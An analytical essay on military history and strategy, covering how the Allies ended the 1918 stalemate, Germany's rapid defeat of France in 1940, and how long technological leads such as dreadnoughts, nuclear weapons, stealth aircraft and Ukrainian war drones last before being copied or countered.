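By 10 August German reserves had reached Amiens and resistance was much stiffer. The Allies did not take the village of Lihons, an objective for 9 August, until the 11th. As in earlier offensives, the advance slowed after an excellent first day, but this time the Allies stopped the attack.

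### How the deadlock ended

Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded all the Allied armies in France since the spring, had spent months watching German offensives lose momentum. He ended each of his own attacks after a few days and started another somewhere else. The British attacked again north of the Somme on 21 August. The Allies launched four big attacks in four days: in the Meuse-Argonne on 26 September, towards Cambrai on the 27th, in Flanders on the 28th and against the Hindenburg Line on the 29th, which they took within a week.

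This avoided the problem of the railways without making the attackers faster. In the invented example, the attacker would stop on the third day, while still ahead, and attack elsewhere. The defender's reinforcements would then keep arriving by train when each battle was nearly over. The Germans had almost thirty fresh divisions in reserve in August, fewer than four in October and two at the armistice in November.

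Historians disagree about why the method worked. One explanation is that the German army was exhausted. History Hit's *How Important Was the Tank for Allied Victory in World War One?* compares 1918 with Cambrai, where the British also had great success with tanks but the Germans still had the reserves to counterattack. By the end of 1918 the Allies were breaking German lines without many tanks.

A second explanation is morale. Up to 30,000 Germans surrendered in the four days at Amiens, many after hardly resisting. The spring offensives had taken German troops through Allied supply dumps, where they saw that their leaders had lied about the enemy's shortages. But soldiers who see that their side has no reserves left have good reason to surrender, so the collapse in morale was probably partly a result of exhaustion.

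The Americans contributed more through their numbers than through their fighting. Their commander, John Pershing, believed in the rifle and bayonet, and his troops repeated mistakes that the French and British had made years earlier. Still, their arrival let the Allies replace their losses, which Germany couldn't do. It also explains why Ludendorff took such a gamble in March.

The case for better Allied methods is often made for one country's army in particular. Military History Matters' *The Hundred Days Offensive* sets out the revisionist argument that, with the French demoralised and the Americans inexperienced, only the British army could have beaten Germany, and that Haig's costly battles of 1916 and 1917 had prepared the way. It is reasonable to argue that attrition in those battles helped, but the claim about the French is weak, because a French army led the decisive counter-attack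 on the Marne in July 1918 and a French general ran the whole campaign.

Neither good methods nor an exhausted enemy seems to have been enough on its own. The Germans had excellent methods in March 1918 but failed against an enemy with plenty of reserves. That autumn, the Americans attacked a worn-out German army with poor methods and, in Krause's account, suffered high casualties for small gains. The Meuse-Argonne was hard country to attack through, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that tired Germans were still dangerous to an unskilled attacker. The Allies won once they had good methods and the Germans had run out of reserves, which Allied attacks since 1916 had helped to use up.

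### Two readings of the stalemate

The Western Front may have stalemated because firepower and railways made every army equally helpless, whatever its quality, or because quality mattered a great deal but both sides improved too quickly for either to keep a lead. The front line would hardly have moved in either case, so its lack of movement can't show which explanation is right. The useful evidence comes from places where one army was clearly better than its enemy or the army beside it.

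In the best-known case, the French and British attacked the same enemy on the morning of 1 July 1916, and British casualties were 36 times as high. The British army had grown more than tenfold in two years and many of its officers were new to their jobs, while the French had learned from the failures of 1915 how to match their objectives to their artillery. The comparison exaggerates the gap between the two armies, because the British attacked with more troops, and the British troops next to the French also did well, which suggests that the German defences were weaker there. Even so, method very likely made some difference. French casualties over time also suggest this, as they fell by nearly half from 1915 to 1916, even though France fought at both Verdun and the Somme in 1916.

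Armies were more clearly mismatched on other fronts. At Gorlice-Tarnów in May 1915, a short German bombardment broke a weak Russian defence, destroyed an army and forced a general retreat. At Caporetto in October 1917, German and Austro-Hungarian troops smashed an Italian army and drove back the entire line. Germany also gained this kind of lead on the Western Front, as at Ypres in April 1915, but lost it within months.

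Philpott and Boff (2019), in *Introduction: Transforming War, 1914–1918*, argue for the second reading. They describe a "dynamic equilibrium" in which innovation and countermeasure kept the stalemate going. They also think the equilibrium eventually broke. When something failed, the German army tended to tighten control from above instead of questioning its ideas, and by the last months of the war the Allies were finding answers faster than the Germans. Philpott and Boff's agreement with Krause is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected historians would be, because Krause has an article in the journal issue they introduce and all three write against the old story of stupid generals. But the mismatches support them, and the dates of the countermeasures are not in dispute.

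The evidence favours the second reading, except that even a large lead that nobody had countered didn't end the war by itself. Russia fought on for two years after Gorlice-Tarnów, and Italy recovered after Caporetto once its reserves arrived. Leads were short because each side copied the other, and nobody could use a lead while it lasted because the attackers' reserves moved too slowly.

That slowness was due in large part to where and when the war was fought. The trenches ran from the North Sea to the Alps, leaving no flank to go round, and the armies were large enough to man the whole line. Both sides had a dense railway network behind it. The eastern front was much longer and the Russians had fewer railways, and armies there sometimes advanced a long way, though the distances then wore them out.

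Technology was also unusually uneven, with transport and communications much better behind the front than beyond it. Armies could move millions of people by train, but they had to walk from the last station. A commander could telephone the capital but couldn't talk to a battalion a mile in front of the trench. These limits didn't last long. The German Panzer II of the late 1930s could do 24.5 miles per hour, go about 100 miles without refuelling and carry a radio, which is part of the reason France fell in six weeks in 1940.

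## How near-equal armies have been beaten quickly

In May 1940 Germany attacked France over much of the ground where the two countries had exhausted each other between 1914 and 1918. This time France signed an armistice after six weeks. The campaign is the best counterexample to the view that near-equal armies always wear each other down slowly.

In the First World War, the defender's reserves had usually arrived in time to prevent this. An attacker can win quickly only if its decision time is shorter than the defender's response time. The decision time is how long the attacker needs to reach a position from which the defender can't recover. The response time is how long the defender needs to recognise the main attack, decide what to do and get troops to the right place.

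### The balance in May 1940

Germany and the Allies (mainly France, Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands) each had about 3.3 million troops. Germany had 141 divisions and the Allies had 135. The Allies had nearly twice as many guns, and France alone had 3,254 tanks in the area against Germany's 2,439. Many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than the German ones. Half of the German soldiers had only a few weeks' training, and horses pulled most of the German army's supplies.

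Germany's main material advantage was in the air, where it had about 5,600 aircraft against fewer than 3,000. Adam Tooze, in *Germany's new form of war*, attributes this largely to a decision to risk the whole Luftwaffe in the opening attack. Ernest May (2000), in *Strange victory*, considers the German forces measurably inferior overall.

France also counts as a near-equal based on what informed people said before the campaign. When Hitler asked for an armoured breakthrough like the one in Poland, his two most senior army generals, Walther von Brauchitsch and Franz Halder, told him that such methods would not work against a first-rate army like the French. Rothbrust (1988), in *The Cut of the Scythe*, describes how the two generals stalled and even discussed getting rid of Hitler. After the Polish campaign, the German army's leaders had rated their own infantry far below the standard of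 1914.

### Drawing the Allies north

The first German plan was a frontal attack through Belgium, which would at best have pushed the Allies back to the Somme. The French expected a battle in central Belgium and had prepared to fight one, according to the Publishers Weekly review of May's *Strange Victory*. In January 1940 a German aircraft carrying part of the plan made a forced landing in Belgium. Allied intelligence doubted the papers were genuine, but the Germans assumed the papers had strengthened the Allies' expectation of an attack through Belgium.

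In February Hitler moved the main attack south to the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills with few good roads. General Erich von Manstein had been arguing for this since October. Seven of the ten panzer (armoured) divisions would go through the hills, cross the river Meuse around Sedan and cut behind the Allied armies. A smaller force would attack the Netherlands and northern Belgium to draw those armies forward.

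The French commander, Maurice Gamelin, made this much easier. The Seventh Army had some of his best mobile divisions and had been part of his general reserve. In March he overruled his staff and ordered it to rush to Breda in the Netherlands if the Germans attacked. Gamelin also had good warnings about the Ardennes. Swiss intelligence found six or seven panzer divisions near the Luxembourg border in March, and on 30 April the French military attaché in Bern predicted an attack at Sedan between 8 and 10 May.

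### Ten days to the Channel

The attack began on 10 May, and the best Allied armies moved into Belgium as planned. Farther south, a German panzer group with more than 41,000 vehicles squeezed onto four routes through the Ardennes. Belgian troops held up one division for about eight hours, then withdrew before the French arrived. French pilots reported armoured columns that first night, but their headquarters assumed the columns were part of a secondary attack.

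On 11 May Gamelin ordered reserve divisions to the Meuse, but the threat from German aircraft kept their trains from moving by day. The Germans reached the river on the 12th. By the 13th, one of their traffic jams stretched about 250 km back to the Rhine. It would have been an excellent target, but French bombers had been attacking farther north and had lost nearly half their strength in two days.

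The French thought they still had time, because their own army would not cross a defended river without first bringing up a lot of artillery, and they expected the Germans to be just as slow. Instead, on 13 May the Germans bombed a narrow stretch of the French line near Sedan for about eight hours and sent infantry and engineers across in rubber boats. The defenders drove back several attempts to cross, and much of the German success came from just six platoons.

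That evening, French infantry on the Bulson ridge, 10 km behind the Meuse, heard a rumour that German tanks had got behind them. They fled, and so did much of their division's artillery. No German tank had yet crossed the river, and the Germans didn't attack the ridge for another twelve hours.

On 14 May Allied bombers attacked the bridges, achieved nothing and lost about 44 percent of their strength. Heinz Guderian, who commanded the leading German corps, turned two of his three panzer divisions west. His superiors had ordered him to stop and consolidate, but he threatened to resign, got permission for a "reconnaissance in force" and kept going. By the next day the French Ninth Army was collapsing, and Guderian's troops had broken into a new French army while it was still assembling. On the 16th a French armoured division was due to counter-attack, but its commander could find only seven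 of his twelve companies, and the Germans overran them as they formed up. That day Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, asked Gamelin where the strategic reserve was, and Gamelin told him there was none.

The Germans reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium and northern France. Those armies made their first serious attempt to cut the German corridor the next day, at Arras. The decision time was ten days, and the response time, counted from the pilots' first reports, was about ten and a half days.

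British and French ships evacuated 338,000 troops from Dunkirk, without most of their equipment. When the Germans attacked south on 5 June, they had 142 divisions against about 65. By then the French had learned to fortify villages for all-round defence and place mobile units behind them, and after 48 hours the Germans still hadn't broken through. France had found this partial countermeasure in only about three weeks, but it no longer had the reserves to make use of it.

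Germany lost about 157,000 killed, wounded and missing in the whole campaign, while the Allies lost nearly 2.1 million, a ratio of about 13 to 1. But 84 percent of the Allied losses were prisoners, and the ratio for killed and wounded alone was about 2.3 to 1. Estimates of the Allied dead vary. A common figure is 73,000, but the New York Review of Books gives 124,000 for France alone. The 13-to-1 ratio was mostly a result of the Allied collapse, so it can't explain the collapse. Germany also lost about 800 tanks, a third of those it started with, and would have struggled to sustain such losses for long.

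### How the Allies could have trapped the Germans

Weisiger thinks the Allies could have cut off and encircled the attackers if they had understood the German plan sooner and sent forces towards the Ardennes. The panzer divisions had driven far ahead of the infantry, most of which was walking, and until it caught up, only a thin line of troops held the corridor behind the tanks. Jennings (2024), in *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France*, notes that the Germans gave the panzer group extra trucks carrying 4,800 tons of supplies to keep it moving. If the Allies had blocked the corridor until those supplies ran out, the best divisions in the German army would have been stuck near the coast without fuel.

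The best time to stop the Germans was probably between 13 and 15 May, when their forces had to cross a few bridges near Sedan. French artillery on the heights to the south could have shelled those bridges, with observers correcting the fire. The French fought hard for the village of Stonne, which changed hands 17 times, but they never regained the heights.

Even small Allied attacks later alarmed the Germans. Charles de Gaulle's armoured division came within a mile of Guderian's headquarters on 19 May, but his superiors refused his request for two infantry divisions to support it. At Arras, two British infantry battalions and 74 tanks frightened the German high command into stopping the panzers for about a day. New York Journal of Books' *Blitzkrieg*, a review of a book by the historian Lloyd Clark, argues that concentrated French tanks could have seriously disrupted or stopped the advance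 on several occasions. That may be too optimistic, since German dive-bombers helped break up both de Gaulle's attack and the one at Arras, and would have gone after a larger one too. But the Allies had a real chance of disrupting or stopping the advance, and many German generals had predicted such a disaster.

### Doctrine, command and luck

Historians disagree about how much credit the Germans deserve for their 1940 victory. Geoffrey Wawro, in the interview *Success of the German Army*, calls it "almost accidental". Karl-Heinz Frieser, in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, thinks Germany had no finished formula for lightning war and that the outcome depended on how well each side coped when things went wrong. The Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* argues that some of the supposed luck was preparation. German tanks, for example, had radios because Guderian had insisted on them.

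The difference in doctrine was large. French doctrine called for a "methodical battle", in which senior headquarters controlled every move and armies avoided improvised encounters, as the historian Julian Jackson explains in Air Force Magazine's *The Fall of France* (2018). German officers could act on their own initiative. Gamelin relied on telephones and couriers to keep his messages secret, and most French tanks had no radio. These weaknesses would have made the French slow wherever the Germans attacked.

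Slowness did not always lose battles, though. At Hannut in Belgium, where the French expected an attack, their tanks knocked out about 160 German ones and lost 105. The Germans held the field afterwards and repaired most of their damaged tanks, but the French had gained the time they wanted. Two days later, at Gembloux, a Moroccan division repelled a German armoured attack. If Germany had made its main attack through central Belgium, as it originally planned, it would probably have faced a much longer fight.

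The choice of where to attack therefore seems to have mattered more than better tactics. But it would have achieved much less without commanders willing to drive for the coast. Halder had accepted the attack at Sedan but removed the independent panzer advance from the plan, and Guderian carried out the advance anyway.

Luck is harder to assess because the campaign happened only once. The panic at Bulson and the success of six platoons on the riverbank were both lucky for the Germans. May and the German generals thought a German victory was unlikely. The generals may have been too pessimistic, since they expected the French to react faster than they did.

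### Israel's air strike in 1967

On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within a few hours, before Egypt could respond. Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. The three countries together had far more people and weapons than Israel, so by numbers alone this victory looks even more impressive than Germany's.

However, informed people had expected Israel to win. Robarge (2005), in *Getting it Right*, recounts that on 23 May the CIA told President Johnson that Israel could hold off attacks on every front, or hold three fronts while attacking on a fourth. A declassified CIA history adds that the analysts thought Israel could win control of the air over Sinai in 24 hours. Israel sent Washington a much gloomier assessment, which the CIA dismissed as a ploy to get weapons and support. Robarge is the CIA's chief historian and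 is describing one of the agency's successes, but the forecasts are in documents dated before the war.

Israel's opponents therefore weren't near-peers the way France was, so their defeat is weaker evidence about wars between equals. It does show that an attacker can still achieve surprise after weeks of public crisis. A few days before the attack, a senior Israeli official complained to the CIA's director that Israel had lost the advantage of surprise by waiting.

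### The same method in 1941

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with many of the commanders and much the same method it had used against France in 1940. Stalin had ignored repeated warnings, and the attack surprised his army at least as badly as the earlier one had surprised the French. German tanks reached Minsk, more than 300 km from the border, in six days. That is farther than the roughly 240 km from Sedan to the Channel.

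The Germans encircled Soviet armies west of Minsk and then around Smolensk in the summer, around Kiev in September, and around Vyazma and Bryansk in October. Any one of these losses might have been enough to defeat France. At Kiev alone, the Germans counted more than 600,000 prisoners.

In France the Germans had trapped their enemy against the sea, but the Soviet army had no coast behind it. Moscow was about 1,000 km from the border. The panzers had averaged about 34 km a day from Sedan to the Channel, and at that pace they would have reached Moscow in a month. They reached Smolensk, nearly two-thirds of the way, by mid-July. By then the infantry was far behind, the trucks were wearing out, and German trains couldn't use the Soviet railways until engineers changed the gauge.

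Hitler then sent much of his armour south to Kiev, and the army did not resume its main advance on Moscow until the start of October. Autumn mud slowed the advance badly. The army reached the outskirts around the beginning of December, and the Soviets counter-attacked with fresh reserves on 5 December. People still argue about whether Germany should have gone straight for Moscow in August. Taking the city might not have ended the war, just as Napoleon's capture of it in 1812 did not make Russia surrender.

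Soviet commanders reacted as slowly as the French had, but this was not fatal because the Red Army raised new divisions faster than it lost them. The Allies lost 61 divisions in May 1940 and had about two weeks to rebuild before the next German offensive.

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* says that victory in France made Hitler overconfident in 1941, when he sent his troops into Russia without winter coats. It groups him with the German planners of 1914 and Vladimir Putin in 2022, who also expected to win quickly.

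### Are decisive battles overrated?

Cathal Nolan's argument that attrition usually decides big wars fits 1941 well. It can also fit 1940, because he sets a high standard for calling a battle decisive. Most famous battles failed to affect "the political outcome of the war of which they are a part", in the words quoted by The Daily Beast's *Do Even Famous Battles Ever Really Affect War's Outcome*. Germany, for example, won at Sedan in 1940 but lost the Second World War. The Modern War Institute discusses Nolan alongside an earlier historian, Russell Weigley, who found that the age when generals most eagerly sought great battles was also an age of "prolonged, indecisive wars".

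Nolan's choice of wars weakens this argument. Mandel (2018), in *Book Review*, notes that Nolan's book focuses on "the biggest wars among the major powers". Wars usually get that big because no early battle ended them, so a study of the biggest wars will find few decisive battles. The Washington Times (2017) reports that battles did decide some small, short wars. If Britain had made peace in the summer of 1940, the fall of France would probably count as another short war decided by battle, even though the fighting at Sedan would have been the same.

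Nolan's standard is also too strict for some purposes. Sedan led to a German occupation that lasted four years, and ending it took a coalition of much larger powers. The advice that single battles rarely matter would have badly misled a French government deciding how to deploy its army in 1940. His warning is more useful to the attacker, who is likely to remember 1940 and forget how many similar plans failed.

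### What an attacker can arrange

Germany quickly broke the enemy's front line in March 1918, May 1940 and June 1941, but only the 1940 attack led to a decisive victory, over France.

| German attack | Speed after breaking in | Defender's reserves | Room to retreat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, March 1918 | Walking pace | Plenty, arriving by rail | Limited | Allies stopped the advance |
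| France, May 1940 | About 34 km a day | Mostly committed to Belgium | Blocked by the sea | France defeated in six weeks |
| Soviet Union, June 1941 | Similar for the first month | Large and growing | 1,000 km to Moscow, and more beyond | No decision |

Like the attack in 1940, the Israeli attack in 1967 moved faster than the defender could react and hit something the defender could not replace in time or move out of reach.

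An attacker can prepare for speed years in advance by buying radios and trucks, training crews and letting junior officers make decisions. Deception is less reliable because it depends on the enemy's decisions. In 1940, Gamelin sent his reserve north largely because of his own ideas about the Netherlands. Jennings thinks deception has become harder since then, and points to Ukraine, where constant surveillance makes it very difficult to hide an attack. This is probably right, but commanders can still misread what surveillance shows them, as French commanders did in 1940 after their pilots saw the columns in the Ardennes.

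No attacker can shrink the enemy's territory, and only a very strong one can prevent a large country from raising new armies. An attacker can choose which enemy to attack and when, but even a well-chosen attack is a gamble. Halder came to support the Sedan plan because he thought Germany's position was hopeless anyway, and even a slight chance of decisive victory was worth taking. Ludendorff reasoned similarly in March 1918, with the Americans on their way. A country that expects to win a long war has much less reason to take such a gamble.

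## How long a military lead lasts before it is copied or countered

The third premise in the argument for quality is that the fighting is decided before the enemy copies or counters the advantage. Some advantages are brief. Germany's surprise with poison gas in 1915 lasted about an afternoon, and in 1940 the French found a partial answer to the panzers in about three weeks. But the United States had stealth aircraft for more than thirty years before China put one into service.

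### Copying a weapon and cancelling it

An enemy can answer a new weapon by copying it or by finding a countermeasure. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, point out that a countermeasure takes away the innovator's benefit without giving the enemy the same ability, as a copy would. Anti-ship missiles may keep American aircraft carriers away from China's coast, but they can't do a carrier's job on the other side of the world. A countermeasure may still be enough for a near-equal that is losing because of one better weapon.

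Countering a weapon is often quicker and cheaper than copying it, because a weapon needs many things to work at once and the enemy has to disrupt only one of them. A modern combat aircraft has about 300,000 components, up from hundreds in the 1930s, and anyone who copies it has to make them all work together. To stop a radio-controlled drone, an enemy only has to break its radio link.

A countermeasure can cost far less than the weapon it counters. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) compared a long-range anti-ship missile, which costs at most a little over $1 million, with the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, which cost over $13 billion. The price of one carrier would buy more than 10,000 missiles, though that leaves out the cost of the satellites and radars that find the ship. Mauro Gilli agreed that countermeasures are often much cheaper, but gave the American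 B-1 bomber as an exception, because it forced the Soviet Union to spend enormous sums on air defence. Nobody found a good defence against atomic bombs, so the Soviet Union had to copy them.

### The useful life of a lead

The useful life of a lead is the time from when one side fields an innovation in quantity to when the enemy has an effective response, whether a copy or a countermeasure. The clock for the response usually starts earlier, when the enemy first sees the innovation or learns of it from spies. So

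useful life = enemy's response time − time needed to field the innovation in quantity

with both times counted from that first sighting. Suppose Arvia uses a new drone for the first time in January and needs eight months to build enough of them to matter. If Boria takes a year to find an answer, Arvia has four good months. If Boria takes six months, the answer is ready before the drone is. Britain gave the Germans this kind of early warning in 1916, when it sent its first 49 tanks to the Somme.

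"In quantity" and "effective" are both matters of judgement, so the dates that follow are approximate.

### HMS Dreadnought and the German reply

The British battleship HMS Dreadnought entered service in December 1906. According to *Dreadnought, HMS* (Abbatiello, 2016), it could fire eight heavy guns to one side when other battleships could fire four, and sustain almost 21 knots when they typically managed 15 to 18. It made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, which far outnumbered Germany's. Critics blamed Admiral Fisher, who had pushed the design through, for throwing away that numerical lead. But other navies were planning similar ships, and the United States laid down two in the month Dreadnought entered service.

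Germany's first dreadnought, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909. Until earlier that year, Britain had only one dreadnought battleship, which was too few to give it a useful lead. Even if the lead is dated from 1908, when Britain added fast battlecruisers, it lasted well under two years.

The Gillis estimate that Germany needed three to five years to match the design, because it had to catch up in turbines and fire control. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British heavy shells hit their targets, compared with 2.3 percent of German ones. German ships were better in some respects, including armour and how well their hulls contained flooding.

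Germany copied the dreadnought very well, but Britain stayed ahead by building more ships. In 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had 17. Under the square law, the German ships would have had to be nearly three times as effective to compensate. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* adds that Germany neglected submarines, which did more damage once war came, because it concentrated on battleships. Germany would probably have done better to spend more on countering the dreadnought.

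### The atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States dropped two on Japan. Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it closely.

The monopoly gave the United States only a limited advantage for much of those four years. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, the United States had only about 50 bombs and few aircraft that could carry them, and it responded with an airlift. But the American lead lasted well beyond the first Soviet test. In 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200. The lead was therefore useful from about 1948 until the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union became able to threaten American cities with a substantial number of weapons.

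The two countries never went to war in that time. The United States used the bomb at the end of its war against Japan, but Japan was already close to defeat, and historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed to its surrender.

### Three attempts to offset numbers

American strategists call a deliberate attempt to make up for an enemy's numbers with technology an "offset". They usually count three.

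The First Offset was President Eisenhower's policy, begun in 1953, of relying on nuclear weapons instead of matching the Soviet army in Europe soldier for soldier. It saved money and the Soviets never attacked, though nobody can show that they would have attacked otherwise. As the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, it became harder to believe that the United States would answer an invasion of Germany with nuclear weapons and accept nuclear retaliation. In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy that again gave conventional forces a larger role.

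The Second Offset, which began in the late 1970s, combined precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and sensors that could find targets far behind the front. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Soviet theorists came to believe that this combination undercut their superiority in troop numbers and their plan to attack in successive waves. The weapons were first used successfully in a large war in 1991, against Iraq, whose mistakes made them look even more effective than they were.

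The American lead in precision weapons lasted about 25 years, and the United States did not fight a near-equal enemy during that time. By 2015 Russia was firing precision cruise missiles into Syria from ships in the Caspian Sea, and China had built a large force of accurate missiles that threatened American bases and ships in the western Pacific. Russian jamming in Ukraine has also made weapons that rely on satellite navigation less accurate, according to CSIS.

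Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the Third Offset in 2014, when the Pentagon thought the lead from the Second was shrinking. The strategy centred on artificial intelligence, autonomous weapons and teams of people and machines. The Pentagon dropped the name within a few years but kept much of the research. Commercial firms developed much of the technology and sold it around the world, so a long lead was less likely from the start than it had been with nuclear weapons and stealth, which came out of secret government programmes.

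| Lead | In quantity from | Effective response | Useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| British dreadnoughts | 1908–09 | German dreadnoughts, 1909–10 | One to two years |
| US nuclear weapons | About 1948 | Soviet arsenal, late 1950s | About 10 years |
| US precision weapons | About 1990 | Chinese and Russian missiles, about 2015 | About 25 years |
| US stealth aircraft | About 1990 | Chinese stealth fighters, early 2020s | About 30 years |

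### Why some innovations spread faster

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains the spread of innovations by whether a country has the money to buy or build the new technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. A cheap weapon that suits an army's existing habits should spread faster than an expensive one that upsets careers and traditions. Even rich countries may never use the expensive weapon well if their armies are rigid. Countries can also respond without technology. Al Jundi's summary of the book, also titled *The Diffusion of Military Power*, lists forming alliances and moving towards neutrality. Britain, for example, began coordinating its fleet with France's in 1912.

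The Gillis think the weapon itself has become the main obstacle to copying it. In their view, a country copying it needs laboratories, test sites and experienced workers that are useful for little else. It also needs tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up on the job and can't fully write down. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar, and engineers can't learn how to avoid such mistakes from stolen blueprints.

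Their best evidence is that the United States has had trouble reproducing its own weapons technology. In the 1980s it made a material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. When it needed more, there were few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped in 2011, would cost about $10 billion. Some of that would presumably have paid for factory equipment and suppliers rather than for recovering lost knowledge.

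The two sides debate this directly in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). If the Gillis are right, the usual worry that technology spreads ever faster is mistaken. Being first may then be worth more than it used to be, as The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) observes.

### Stealth aircraft

China tried to copy the F-22, but its J-20 entered service in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, with weaker engines and a shape that radar could detect more easily from the side and rear. The J-20 fell short even though Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters, and China had obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. China also spent about $22 billion on a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015.

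China still has engine trouble with its J-20 stealth fighter. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the upgraded J-20s rehearsing for an air show on 4 December still had the older engines. Nobody outside China knows how many aircraft have the new one. Chinese engines may last only a quarter as long as Western ones, according to an analysis by RUSI, a British defence institute, cited in 19FortyFive's *Not So Mighty Dragon*.

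But the same analysis estimates that China builds about 120 J-20s a year. *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) compares roughly 500 of them with the 187 F-22s that the United States built. Under the square law, an F-22 would have to be about seven times as effective as a J-20 for the F-22s alone to match the J-20 fleet, which is not far below RAND's upper limit of nine. This comparison understates American strength because it leaves out more than a thousand F-35s that the United States and its allies have received. Even so, China has largely ended the American monopoly on stealth fighters with an aircraft that is probably worse. The Gillis were right that matching performance is hard, but a country can also end a rival's lead by building many adequate copies.

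Their comparison with the dreadnought is also weaker than it looks. They treat China as an easy test for the view that copying has become easier, because China had faster growth and better spies than Germany. But Germany in 1906 was already building modern battleships and had superb steelmakers, whereas China in the 1990s had experience only with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. A country that starts further behind will take longer, however complex the weapon is. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts their case for the most advanced weapons but objects that they say little about the arms trade. A country that can't copy a good fighter can sometimes buy one, as China did when it ordered 24 Su-35s from Russia.

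There is also some support for Horowitz in a US Air Force analysis that found China overrates stealth technology. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), which describes the analysis, attributes American success to using stealth aircraft as one part of a coordinated air campaign. The Air Force has an interest in believing this, but Horowitz would expect this sort of organisational gap.

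Countering stealth has also been slow. Serbia shot down an F-117 in 1999 with a missile system from the early 1960s, helped by American crews who had flown predictable routes, but this didn't give Serbia a reliable defence. CSIS credits stealth with making possible the 2025 strikes on well-defended targets in Iran. Russia sells its S-400 air defence system as an answer to stealth, but Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) notes that Russia has no reliable way to test it against an aircraft known to be stealthy. Satellites may offer a better answer, because stealth hides an aircraft from radar but not from a camera. China already has satellites with optical sensors in high orbit, though clouds limit what they can detect.

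### The drone contest in Ukraine

Cheap drones, by contrast, were copied quickly. Early in the war, Ukraine began turning first-person-view (FPV) racing drones, which a pilot steers through video goggles, into flying bombs. Russia copied them in time to use them against Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023, according to CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024). Volunteers on both sides bought commercial parts and assembled the drones themselves. Russia's defence ministry was reluctant to adopt civilian technology, but this delayed Russia only a little.

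Both armies learned to jam the drones' radio links within months. They also hung wire nets, rammed drones with other drones, and used tracking software to find and attack the pilots. Protecting each drone against jamming would have made it much more expensive, so at first the armies mostly bought more drones instead.

In the spring of 2024 Russia started using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long. The pilot's commands travel through the cable, so jamming has no effect. Ukraine had its own by early 2025. The cable is heavy and can snag or break, and CSIS doubts that armies could use thousands of these drones at once. Armies can still counter them with nets or by attacking their pilots.

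Machine vision lets a drone get past jamming without a cable. A human picks the target, and software steers the drone through the last stretch after the radio link is lost. Ruzic (2026) reports in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that Ukraine began using such drones, called Bumblebees, by early 2025. They had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring and have flown thousands since. Russian engineers who examined captured Bumblebees praised the quality of their components. Russia's Lancet, a larger attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000, uses smuggled American computer modules for the same purpose.

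Ukraine at first relied mainly on guns, jamming and expensive missiles against Russia's long-range Shahed drones. By 2025 it was ramming them with cheap interceptor drones.

| Innovation | Response | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV attack drones, 2022 | Russian copies, by summer 2023 | A year |
| FPV drones on both sides, 2023 | Widespread jamming | Months |
| Widespread jamming, 2023 | Russian fibre-optic drones, spring 2024 | A year |
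| Russian fibre-optic drones, 2024 | Ukrainian copies, by early 2025 | Under a year |
| Widespread jamming, 2023 | Ukrainian machine vision, early 2025 | Up to two years |
| Russian Shahed attacks, autumn 2022 | Ukrainian interceptor drones, by 2025 | Over two years |

These delays are between major changes, and smaller changes come faster. Ruzic writes that the Lancet's makers respond to complaints from the front within weeks, and that they were still fitting better antennas, warheads and video links in early 2026. The evidence is too weak to support Ruzic's further view that sanctions and shortages have made Russia's drones deadlier than the West's more careful programmes could. The Lancet's 77.7 percent hit rate is a Russian claim, and CNAS warns that the videos from this war show almost nothing but successful strikes.

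According to CNAS's study of the war in Ukraine, drones gave neither side a decisive edge because each side copied or countered the other so quickly that no lead lasted. This was still true in late 2026, but other parts of the study, which covers the war only up to August 2023, are out of date. At that time, humans steered nearly all the drones, jamming was the best defence, and artillery did far more damage than small drones could. Fibre-optic cables and machine vision have since made jamming less effective, and Ukraine now has far more drones.

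Drones suit Horowitz's theory in one respect, since they cost little and an army could start using them without reorganising. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the fear of drone wars already looked "surreal", because drones were hard to develop, needed elaborate communications and were vulnerable to basic countermeasures. Drones did prove vulnerable, but this mattered less than Gilli expected because they were cheap enough to lose. The Gilli brothers' theory does fit Russia's military reconnaissance drones, such as the Orlan-10, which rely on specialised technology. CNAS found that Ukraine had been unable to match them.

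Using drones well may still take the kind of upheaval Horowitz describes. Osburg and colleagues think the Pentagon would have to change its doctrine, training, organisation and culture to get the full benefit.

### When a short lead is long enough

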